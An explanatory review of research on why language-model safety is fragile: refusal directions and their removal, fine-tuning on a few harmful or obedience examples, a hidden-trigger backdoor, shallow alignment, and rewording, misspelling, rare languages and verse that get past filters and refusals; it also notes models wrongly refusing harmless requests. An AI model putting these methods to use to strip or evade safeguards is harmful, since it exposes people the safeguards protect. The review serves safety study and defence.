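Chat models also decline requests that are not dangerous, such as questions about the model's childhood, requests to summarise a text the user left out, and tasks the model has no means of doing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether all kinds of refusal use the same direction. They compared the refusal directions for 11 sets of requests in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The sets included hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

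The directions for different kinds of refusal clearly differed. Cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two directions are, is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In the Gemma model, it was typically 0.4 to 0.6 between two kinds of refusal, and close to 0 for a few pairs. Estimates of the same kind's direction from different requests usually agreed to 0.95 or better, so noise alone doesn't explain the differences. The directions for safety refusals were more like one another than like those for refusing incomplete or impossible requests.

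Strengthening any of the directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, selected so that the unaltered model refused half of each. When any of the 11 directions was strongly increased, Gemma refused at least 92% of both groups. Llama and Qwen mostly behaved the same way. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised Llama's refusal rate only to 65–70% and left Qwen's close to the starting 50%.

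Some of this agreement arises because strong steering makes the models refuse nearly everything, largely regardless of the direction used. At a lower strength, the share of harmless requests that Gemma refused ranged from 47% to 100%, depending on the direction. But every direction acted as a general control on refusal, and increasing its strength never made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

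The choice of direction had more effect on the wording. Gemma responded that it was an AI and could not act in the physical world when pushed along the direction for questions that treat it as human, but described the request as illegal or harmful when pushed along a safety direction. A language model classified all of Gemma's refusals from the first direction as limits on ability, and all of those from the main safety direction as safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where safety or ethics was the most common type for both directions, at 48% for the first and 80% for the main safety direction.

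Removing a direction gave less uniform results than strengthening one. Without the safety direction, the models gave far fewer safety refusals, but they still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the four non-safety groups (requests that were incomplete, had no definite answer, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as human). The safety direction is evidently not necessary for these refusals.

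A second test pooled refused requests of all 11 kinds. Removing the main safety direction turned only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals into answers, 12.5% of Qwen's and 14.1% of Llama's. These figures are hard to reconcile with the sharp fall in safety refusals in the first test, because about 65% of the pooled requests were of the safety kind. Removing a single direction based on a mixture of all 11 kinds instead eliminated between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals in the three models. So one direction can account for most refusals of many kinds, but a direction estimated from one kind of refusal may approximate it poorly.

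### How many directions can act as one control

Geometry explains much of the difference between strengthening a refusal direction and removing one. If two refusal directions have a similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found, pushing the activations along the first also moves them half as far along the second. Doubling the push makes up the difference, so a strong enough push along either direction can substitute for a push along the other.

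Removing a direction can only reduce an activation's component along it to zero. If an activation lies along the second direction, removing the first takes away only 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter, of its length along the second. The remaining three quarters may still trigger a refusal. Eleven directions can therefore look interchangeable when researchers strengthen them but quite distinct when researchers remove them.

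Joad and colleagues looked for what different kinds of refusal share by using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. They used 16,384 features at each of three layers of the Gemma model. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, they picked the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 of these features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 sets. The rest appeared in only some sets, and certain features matched particular styles, such as brief replies saying that the request made no sense or repeated legal disclaimers.

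On this account, each refusal direction combines a shared core, which affects whether the model refuses, with features of its own, which affect how it phrases the refusal. The overlap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because ten of the eleven kinds of refusal drew their harmless requests from the same pool, and anything unusual about that pool would show up on all ten lists. But the account also explains why removing the mixed direction worked so well, since mixing many kinds of refusal should keep the common part and average out the rest.

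### Recognising harm and declining to help

Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect and left open what it represents, noting that it could equally stand for something like "harm" or "danger". In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

Zhao and colleagues compared the activations of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 models at the end of the user's request and at the end of the full prompt, just before the answer begins. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model mistakenly answered grouped with those for harmful requests it refused, but by the end of the prompt they grouped with those for harmless requests it answered. The earlier activations apparently reflect whether a request is harmful, and the later ones whether the model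 is about to refuse. In Llama-2, the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1, according to the researchers' conference slides.

Adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to tell whether the directions have different functions. They asked the models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The models normally answered "No" for a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The team concludes that the harmfulness direction changes how the model classifies the request, while the refusal direction produces a refusal without changing the classification.

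"No" is hard to interpret here because it is also a natural way to start a refusal. The slides include the opposite case, a plainly harmful request to which the model normally answered "Certainly" but answered "No" when the refusal direction was added. The direction probably pushed the model towards negative words whatever the question was, since it would be odd for a refusal direction to make a harmful request look harmless.

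A reader of the team's online summary similarly pointed out that someone who answers "No" to a question has not declined to answer it. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by drawing out words that express refusal, and said that the models might respond in a mixture of ways if they were not limited to two answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how a model classifies a request, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not.

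Measuring harmfulness at the end of a request is also risky. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the last word or punctuation mark explained most of the variation along the supposed harm direction. In that experiment, 84% of the harmful requests ended in a word rather than a punctuation mark, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so the direction may largely have tracked punctuation. The direction that Zhao and colleagues found probably captures more than punctuation, because punctuation could not easily turn "No" into "Certainly". The way requests group together is weaker evidence by itself.

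*HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions are separate in five model families, though the separation varies by layer. The two directions are close together in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late layers.

The distinction between refusing and recognizing harm helps resolve an apparent conflict over meaningless strings that get past refusal. Arditi and colleagues saw activity along the refusal direction fall sharply when they added such a string, whereas earlier work by Zou and colleagues found that similar strings barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be true if the strings suppress refusal but leave the recognition of harm mostly intact. Zhao and colleagues also saw this pattern with some other types of jailbreak and in models they had trained to accept harmful requests.

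Recognition of harm may then be a sturdier basis for a safeguard. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that uses the model's own representation of harmfulness. It correctly identified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to get past the Qwen2 model, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained as a filter, identified 17.8%.

### The same direction in 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated a set of English requests into 13 other languages and tested each language with 572 harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction they had found in English greatly increased harmful answers in every language where the models normally refuse, across models from four families. This suggests that the direction doesn't merely reflect English phrases such as "I'm sorry". If it did, removing it should have had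 little effect in a language such as Thai.

Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked just as well. Removing any one of them made the models answer close to 90% or more of harmful requests in the other languages. The team found that the directions from different languages are roughly parallel, which explains why one can substitute for another. This supports the idea of a shared control, since the same direction governs refusal even when the wording and script change completely.

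The unaltered models were much less consistent across languages. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of the harmful requests in English but 82.9% in Yoruba. For the Gemma model, the figures were 0.4% and 56.6%. Removing the English direction raised Gemma's Yoruba figure to about 87%, so the unaltered model did have some working refusal in Yoruba. Machine translation may have distorted these numbers a little, because Wang and colleagues translated the answers into English before a separate model judged them.

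Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to weak separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English, which leaves harmful requests producing too little of the signal that triggers refusal. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Minionese*, which covers 18 languages. They found that in languages with little training data, harmful requests often fail to activate a refusal mechanism that is itself intact. A single shared control therefore doesn't guarantee equal protection, because harmful requests must also trigger it reliably in every language.

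### Larger and newer models

Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not extend to larger or later models, and three studies from 2026 provide evidence on this. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, found that removing a single direction from a model with 320 billion parameters lowered its refusal rate by 41 to 89 percentage points across seven sets of harmful requests, although it still refused some requests about violence, sexual content and hate. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that suppressing one neuron, a single unit of the network, was enough to get past most refusals in seven models with between 1.7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of older and newer releases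 and found that removing refusal had not become uniformly harder. After the removal of refusal directions, the newer model in each pair kept between 1 percentage point less refusal and 37 points more than the older one.

All three studies used open-weight models. Only the developers of the strongest hosted models can run the same tests to find out whether refusal is equally concentrated in those models.

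## Why can a few training examples undo safety training?

Removing the refusal direction requires access to a model's activations, which customers of a hosted model do not have. Fine-tuning does not require that access, because some companies sell it as a service. In 2023, fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to remove most refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid service, and the smallest Llama-2 chat model, whose weights Meta had released. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The study's harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

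The study describes three levels of risk, based on how visible the danger is in the training data. At the first level, the examples pair harmful requests with harmful answers. At the second, they contain nothing harmful but train the model to put obedience first. At the third, they come from ordinary public datasets that developers use to make models more helpful.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2 7B, before and after |
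|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The original safety training of such models uses thousands or millions of examples. The models had become willing to answer harmful requests in general, and had not just memorised a few bad answers, because none of the test requests appeared among the training examples.

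The obedience result depended on a change to the input as well as a change to the weights, because the researchers put the same instruction to obey into both the training examples and the test requests. That instruction alone did not get past the original models' safeguards.

Training on the harmless datasets weakened safety less, and the effect varied by type of request. The models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with others. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered some categories better than others.

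### What safety training changes

A year later, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), a team that included several of the same researchers, proposed an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared two chat models, from the Llama-2 and Gemma families, with their base models. They claim that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of a model's response.

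The first clue was how similarly the refusals began. On the 330 harmful requests, the Llama model opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma model with a single phrase 96.7% of the time.

The team then gave the base models, which had no safety training, the opening words of a refusal and let them continue. Without those words, the Llama base model produced harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. With them, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The base models had already learned in pre-training that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by making a model more likely to begin with a refusal.

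To find out whether it had done so, the team measured how far the chat model's predictions differed from the base model's at each position in an answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities departs from another. If the chat model gives each possible next token *w* the probability P(w), and the base model gives it Q(w), the divergence is

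D = Σ P(w) × ln( P(w) / Q(w) )

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two models agree exactly.

Suppose only two openings are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. The chat model gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and the base model 0.30 and 0.70. The divergence is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.30) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.70), or about 1.09. Now suppose both models are ten words into a harmful answer and again have two possible next words. The chat model gives them 0.60 and 0.40, and the base model 0.55 and 0.45. The divergence is about 0.005, roughly 200 times smaller.

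Qi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They measured the divergence between the chat model's predictions and those of a model with no safety training, along a set of harmful answers to the test requests. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answers, where the two models' predictions were close.

When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases, up from close to zero without them. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%. The model still avoided harmful content in the other 43% of cases, so even "shallow" safety training can provide some protection beyond the opening.

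### Why a small update can erase it

To give a harmful answer, the model must start answering and then continue. In the made-up example, the base model starts with probability 0.70 and then continues with probability 0.90, so the chance of a harmful answer is 0.70 × 0.90, or 63%. Safety training lowers the first probability to 0.02 and leaves the second unchanged, which reduces the chance to 1.8%. The model looks safe, but a later update can restore the old behaviour by raising only the first probability.

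Fine-tuning on harmful answers is well suited to undoing safety training because its early updates act most strongly on the few tokens that safety training changed most. Each training step raises the model's score for the next token in the example, and the push on that score is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives the token. The push is 0.98 for an opening token with a probability of 0.02, but only 0.10 for a later token with a probability of 0.90.

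Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples and found that the error and the resulting gradient were largest at the first few tokens, where the model's predictions also changed most. The share of requests that got harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

To test whether the opening was responsible, the researchers repeated the training while holding the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to their original values and leaving later tokens much freer to change. The model then gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. This is better evidence than the pattern of divergence alone, because it shows that the attack largely fails when the opening can barely change.

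### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues gave an informal explanation for why safety training mainly affects how an answer begins. People who write model answers for training do not normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, so the model has no such examples to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it writes itself. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it is rarely trained to recover from a harmful opening.

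Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), turned the second part of this argument into a theorem. The analysis tracks h_t, the expected harm of the complete answer given its first *t* tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the expected harm is 0.5 before the model starts writing. It drops to 0 if the first token begins a refusal or rises to 1 if that token begins an answer, and later tokens don't change it.

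Young proved that the training signal at position *t* is the average of

Cov( h_t , ∇ log P(y_t | y_<t) )

where y_t is the token at that position, y_<t stands for the tokens before it, and ∇ log P describes how a change in the weights would affect the token's probability. The covariance measures whether the choice of token goes together with more or less expected harm. If every possible token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero, and training has no reason to prefer one token over another. Young calls the last position that still affects the outcome the harm horizon. Beyond it, the signal is exactly zero.

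The proof assumes that training minimises a fixed harm score for the complete answer plus a penalty for moving away from the base model, and it covers a single request and reply. Under some further assumptions, including a small weight on harm, the divergence from the base model is also concentrated where the expected harm changes most. In a real model the same weights produce every token, so changes to the opening can still shift later predictions as a side effect. Young shows that beyond the horizon these shifts are uncorrelated with harm.

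Young concludes that standard training cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers carry it out. That follows only if the harm horizon is short. An answer that starts by agreeing to help may still turn out vague, wrong or incomplete, and a sensible judge would score it as less harmful, so later tokens should carry some signal. In a graded version of the theorem, positions with little influence on harm receive a weak signal instead of none. This version is more realistic, and it is also consistent with the partial protection that Qi and colleagues found after 40 harmful tokens.

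*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the base model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already predicts the rest well, so training has little to correct in the later words. The analysis covers training on written refusals and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The theorem assumes that after some position, the base model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. The influence of the weights on later predictions is then at most proportional to √(2ε), which is about 0.14 when ε = 0.01. The theorem also requires small training steps and limits on how sharply the model's predictions respond to changes in its weights.

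Real models satisfy the main assumption only loosely. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers, but it levelled off at around 0.5 instead of approaching 1. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 1, and the ceiling is so high that any model would satisfy it. Lyu and colleagues accept that the measurements support only a softer form of their assumption. The mechanism is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish how strongly it operates in real models.

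Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also attribute the pattern partly to a training signal that decays over the course of an answer. Qi, Qiu and colleagues, in *Shallow Preference Signals*, found that the signal that distinguishes preferred from rejected answers in the training data is often concentrated in the early tokens. These explanations are compatible, and several may apply to the same model.

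Researchers still usually describe current models' alignment as shallow. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) treats this as a known property and bases a defence on it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, is more cautious. It considers the evidence compatible with shallow alignment in the models and settings studied, but not enough to show that post-training changes only a model's style.

### Harmless data

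Theories of shallow alignment explain why harmful examples undo safety training so quickly, but they explain less well why a model refuses fewer harmful requests after training on maths problems or summaries, since nothing in that data rewards a harmful answer.

By a simple geometric argument, a few training examples shouldn't undo safety training. Suppose that safety depends on 1,000 directions in a space of one billion weights. Only about a millionth of a random update's squared length would lie along those directions, so the update should leave safety almost untouched.

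Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning can start out harmless in this sense and then turn towards the sensitive directions. Their theory requires that safety depend strongly on a small number of directions in the weights, that the first updates point almost entirely away from them, and that the curvature of the new task's error turn later updates towards them. The distance moved along the sensitive directions then grows at least with the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of that distance, and so at least with the fourth power of time. At that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, which could look like a sudden failure after a quiet start.

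The theory applies to the early part of training and, in its simplest form, assumes that the original model behaves perfectly. Springer and colleagues tested parts of it on two small models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. They confirmed that sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions, as the first condition requires. All seven fine-tuning datasets, including three with ordinary, harmless content, made the models more harmful.

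When the team updated all the weights, the overlap between an update and the sensitive directions separated the more damaging datasets from the less damaging ones, with one exception. The relationship was unclear for a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by limiting how the weights can change. These results support the idea that overlap matters, but they don't test the fourth-power rule.

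The content of the data may matter too. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) relate the loss of safeguards to how similar the safety training data is to the fine-tuning data.

The damage from harmless data also depends heavily on the model. In 2024, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma chat models on three ordinary tasks.

| Task | Llama-2 7B, before and after | Gemma 7B, before and after |
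|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 1.5% → 23.4% | 1.8% → 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 1.5% → 15.4% | 1.8% → 2.8% |
| Solving maths problems | 1.5% → 3.3% | 1.8% → 2.9% |

The Llama model answered many more harmful requests after two of the tasks, while the Gemma model hardly changed. But fine-tuning Gemma on 100 harmful examples raised the rate at which it answered harmful requests to 81.6%. So a model that still refuses harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning can stop refusing them after fine-tuning aimed at its refusals.

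Fine-tuning on harmless data can also break classifier filters, since they are models too. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports tests on three of them, Llama Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian. Granite Guardian was the worst affected, and its refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%. All of its outputs became ambiguous, which means it stopped giving usable verdicts rather than simply becoming more permissive.

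### How few weights carry safety

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, but safety may depend on relatively few of them. The best-known early evidence comes from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei and colleagues, 2024). As Springer and colleagues describe the result, altering a particular 3% of the weights made safety collapse, while altering a random 3% had a negligible effect, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the collapse. Still, 3% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model is 210 million.

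Later estimates are lower. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) summarises several studies as showing that models need less than 1% of their parameters to suppress harmful content. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that process images and text. Switching off a small set of neurons damaged safety far more than switching off random neurons, but both had a similarly small effect on general abilities. In the most extreme example, Kazemi and colleagues got past most refusals by suppressing a single neuron.

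But the few weights essential to safety may also affect other behaviour. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe and colleagues (2026) searched five Llama and Qwen models for directions in the weights and activations that affected only safety. The directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour, and requests with different safety implications activated overlapping representations.

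These findings conflict less than they seem to. Switching off neurons shows which parts of the model refusal depends on. Those parts can be small and still rely on machinery that the model also uses for everything else. The findings of Ponkshe and colleagues do mean that it is harder to protect safety by blocking changes to the relevant directions during later training, because that would also block useful learning.

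### Is this one targeted change?

Random changes to a model's weights provide a useful comparison. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) altered the weights of four open chat models in random directions and by different amounts. Refusals stayed intact until the changes reached a certain size, then disappeared abruptly, whereas the models' general abilities declined gradually from the start. The team calls the safe region around each model a "safety basin". They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, but also checked that the models still wrote fluently after refusals had failed.

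The models stayed safe when fine-tuning kept their weights within a region called the basin, but fine-tuning on harmful examples moved them out of it. Refusals can therefore survive some changes to the weights, and the direction of the change matters.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples can therefore reasonably be called one targeted change. It is one kind of change, made in one place, and it mainly affects the opening of the answer. The experiment that protected the first five tokens is the evidence that the safeguard depends on that opening. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the change consisted of ten examples in a single training run.

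The label "one targeted change" fits the other two risk levels less well. The obedience test changed the input as well as the weights. Harmless fine-tuning is not targeted, because the person doing it wants a better summariser or maths tutor and the model loses some refusals by accident. Its effect on refusals is also weak evidence that the safeguard rests on a single feature, since broad changes to the weights can damage several features at once.

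### Hosted services and open weights

In 2023, inspecting customers' training examples offered little protection. Qi and colleagues found that OpenAI's screening of training data did not stop any of their attacks. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged 17 of the 100 harmful requests and 21 of the 100 harmful answers. GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave all 100 harmful examples the worst score, so better screening was already possible. However, neither GPT-4 nor the other tools flagged the ten obedience examples.

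Testing a model after training can miss harmful behavior that appears only with a hidden trigger. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to only 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests, but to 63.3% when the requests contained the trigger. An inspector who didn't know the trigger would probably have approved the model.

GPT-4, a stronger hosted model, was also vulnerable. Peng and colleagues cite work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed its protections with a 95% success rate after training it on 340 examples through OpenAI's service.

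Those figures describe the services of that time. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI their results before publishing them, and the company may have added protections since. But researchers still treat this route of attack as open. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) designed a defence against an attacker who can only send requests to a hosted model and upload training examples to it. They tested it on their own small models, so their work doesn't show how easily any commercial service would fail today.

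Open-weight models are still vulnerable. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that versions with the refusals edited out appear within days of the release of essentially every popular open model. Fine-tuning on a single prompt can also remove refusals. The largest open models are now nearly as capable as the strongest proprietary ones, so an altered copy is more useful to an attacker than an altered Llama-2 was in 2023. Developers have tried to make safety training harder to remove before they release a model, but Russinovich cites large-scale tests in which these defences weakened when attackers varied their fine-tuning.

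## Why do rewording and encoding get past filters?

Most users of a hosted model can change only the text they send. The safeguards they face are filters and the refusals the model learned in training. Rewording defeats either one if it removes what the safeguard responds to but keeps the meaning clear enough for the model to answer.

### Matching words

The simplest filter is a list of banned words. Suppose a bicycle shop runs an online forum and wants to hide messages about a rival brand called Bolt. A program hides any message that contains a word on the list. It hides "my new Bolt is great" and also "I lost a bolt from my saddle", because it checks only the spelling.

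A keyword list is about as pure as a single-feature safeguard can be. Its designers know that it depends on the presence of listed words, and the saddle message shows that those words trigger the filter even when nothing is wrong. Anyone can avoid the filter by writing "Bollt" or "the brand with the lightning logo", and cyclists on the forum will still understand.

The shop could add misspellings to the list, but "Bolt" alone has 4 × 25 = 100 with one wrong letter and 6 × 25² = 3,750 with two, without counting added or missing letters. The program could instead treat near matches as matches. That would catch all 100 single errors, but they include ordinary words such as "bold", "belt" and "boat". The lightning logo would still get through, because that description shares no words with the list.

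These ways of evading filters are not new. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes deliberate misspelling as a way to get past both spam filters and content moderation, and compares it to the coded language that became popular under totalitarian regimes.

Keyword filters are still used because they need little computing power. *FLAME* (Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues, 2025) describes one that checks a chat model's answers. The researchers chose the topics to block and had a language model write 30 variations on each. Their program matches short sequences of words in a normalised form, so small differences don't prevent a match. Building the list takes a few hours on one ordinary processor. The list covers far more wordings than a person would type by hand, but still only those that a person or model came up with.

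Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded about two million public chat messages from four games on Roblox, a platform popular with children. Roblox's automatic filter had replaced part of the text with hash signs in 88,273 of them, or about 4%. The researchers then followed 94 users whose messages the filter had repeatedly masked. These users respelled words, rephrased sentences, switched to code words or spread one message over several lines. Some kept trying variants until one passed. The hash signs helped them by showing which words had triggered the filter.

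The study doesn't show how common this is, because the researchers picked users with at least seven masked messages. They also couldn't see how the system works internally. But the pattern fits a filter that judges each message by itself, which can miss a meaning spread across several messages. Kaushik and colleagues recommend judging whole stretches of conversation. They say this would take far more computing power, so they suggest reserving the closest monitoring for users the filter has already caught several times.

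### What a learned classifier adds

A learned classifier replaces the list with a score. Developers train it on texts labelled harmful or harmless, and it learns how strongly different words and patterns go with each label. In a very simple version, the classifier adds up the weights of the phrases it finds to get a total *s*, and turns that into a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The filter blocks the text if p is above 0.5. Suppose the bicycle shop trains a filter on old messages about its rival, and it learns a weight of 2 for "their shop", 1 for "cheaper" and 0.5 for "frame", with a starting value of −3. A message with all three phrases gets a total of 0.5, so p is 0.62 and the filter blocks it. A keyword list would have missed that message because it never names the brand. But if the writer replaces "cheaper" with "better value", which has no weight, the total is −0.5, p is 0.38, and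 the message stays up.

The classifiers that companies attach to chat models, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, are far better than this. They are usually language models themselves, so they have learned that "cheaper" and "better value" mean nearly the same thing. But their outputs can still depend on wording that has nothing to do with harm.

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six openly available guard models, another name for classifiers of this kind. They had a language model paraphrase its own answers and checked whether any paraphrase changed the guard's verdict. One guard model gave a polite refusal a safety score of 0.98 out of 1 and a differently worded refusal 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

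Paraphrasing changed the verdict for fewer than 1% of the answers that a guard model was confident were safe. Among answers the guard was confident were unsafe, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for between 36% and 75%, depending on the model. These reversals matter more for a filter because they let harmful answers through.

The exact percentages may be imprecise. Several are round numbers (50%, 60%, 75%), which suggests that few answers fell in the confidently unsafe group. A small language model also judged whether each paraphrase kept its meaning, and if it wrongly accepted even one in a set, a reasonable change of verdict could count as a failure. The experiment changed the wording of answers, not requests, so it tests filters that check what a model has written.

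Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give every paraphrase of an answer the same score. When they used the average score as the target, the models drifted towards calling everything safe, which is consistent but useless. A more cautious target cut the average rate of reversals from 44.5% to 24.7% in the larger Llama Guard model and from 27.9% to 9.1% in the larger Granite Guardian, and both models became about two percentage points more accurate on a separate test.

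The improvement carried over only partly to styles missing from the training, such as legal language and pirate talk. In those two models, confident "unsafe" verdicts became steadier, but confident "safe" verdicts became less steady. For Granite Guardian, the share of safe verdicts that at least one paraphrase reversed rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. The training apparently made the models less sensitive to the kinds of rewording it included, more than to rewording in general.

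### Forms of language that safety training missed

A chat model's own refusals can fail in a similar way. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls the reason mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers a very wide range of text, including many languages, technical notations and encoded text, while safety training uses a much smaller and more ordinary set of requests. The model can therefore follow instructions in some forms in which it was never trained to refuse them.

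Suppose a model can follow requests in 100 forms, but its safety training covered only 60 of them. If refusal doesn't carry over to the other 40, harmful requests in those forms can get through. A model that could follow only the 60 covered forms would have no such gap. If a more capable successor can follow 150 forms after the same safety training, the gap grows to 90. This is why Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not fix the problem by itself and could make it worse.

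They named a second type of failure, competing objectives, in which a request makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. In 2023 they used the two ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the strongest models. The attacks got past the refusals on all 32 requests in a set drawn from the developers' own safety tests.

Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data, so their explanation rested partly on a guess that unusual encodings were missing from it. They recommended "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects. For example, if the chat model can decode a text but a separate filter can't, the filter's score won't reflect what the text means.

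Languages are a better test than encodings, because researchers can rank them by how much training text exists. Ifebi and colleagues translated 385 harmful requests and gave them to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For the Llama model, the success rate averaged about 8% in the languages with the most training text and over 70% in those with little. They counted every coherent answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, so the higher figure probably includes many useless answers.

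A simple classifier trained on the models' activations could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in all but the rarest languages. In those languages, the models seem to fail to recognise harm as well as to refuse.

### Verse and prose

Models have seen plenty of poetry, and it is not an encoding, but putting harmful requests in verse can still draw more unsafe answers. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, Qwen3-14B, the same set of harmful requests in prose and in verse. The model gave unsafe answers to 125 of 1,197 prose requests (10.4%) and 563 of 1,200 verse requests (46.9%).

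The comparison between the prose and verse sets doesn't show that rhyme and metre defeat safety training, because the poems also disguised the requests. The prose came from a standard safety benchmark, and another language model wrote the verse. The team told it to disguise each request as well as put it into a poem, and to ask for practical guidance, so some poems may have been more forceful requests for a usable answer than the originals. The poems were also over three times as long.

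Sorokoletova and colleagues used 30 pairs of poem and prose to test which features of some of the poems mattered. Removing the rhyme turned 5 of 30 harmful answers into refusals. Adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers, but in all seven cases the writer had to replace an explicit word to make the rhyme. When the team moved the explicit vocabulary back into the poems and took it out of the prose, the outcomes changed with it. Swapping in fairly neutral words had no such effect.

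That looks a lot like a keyword filter the model has learned. But the team found no single poetic device that was necessary or sufficient, and they think the effects of unusual style and missing vocabulary add up. Thirty pairs aren't really enough to distinguish these explanations, and changing one feature of a poem usually changes others.

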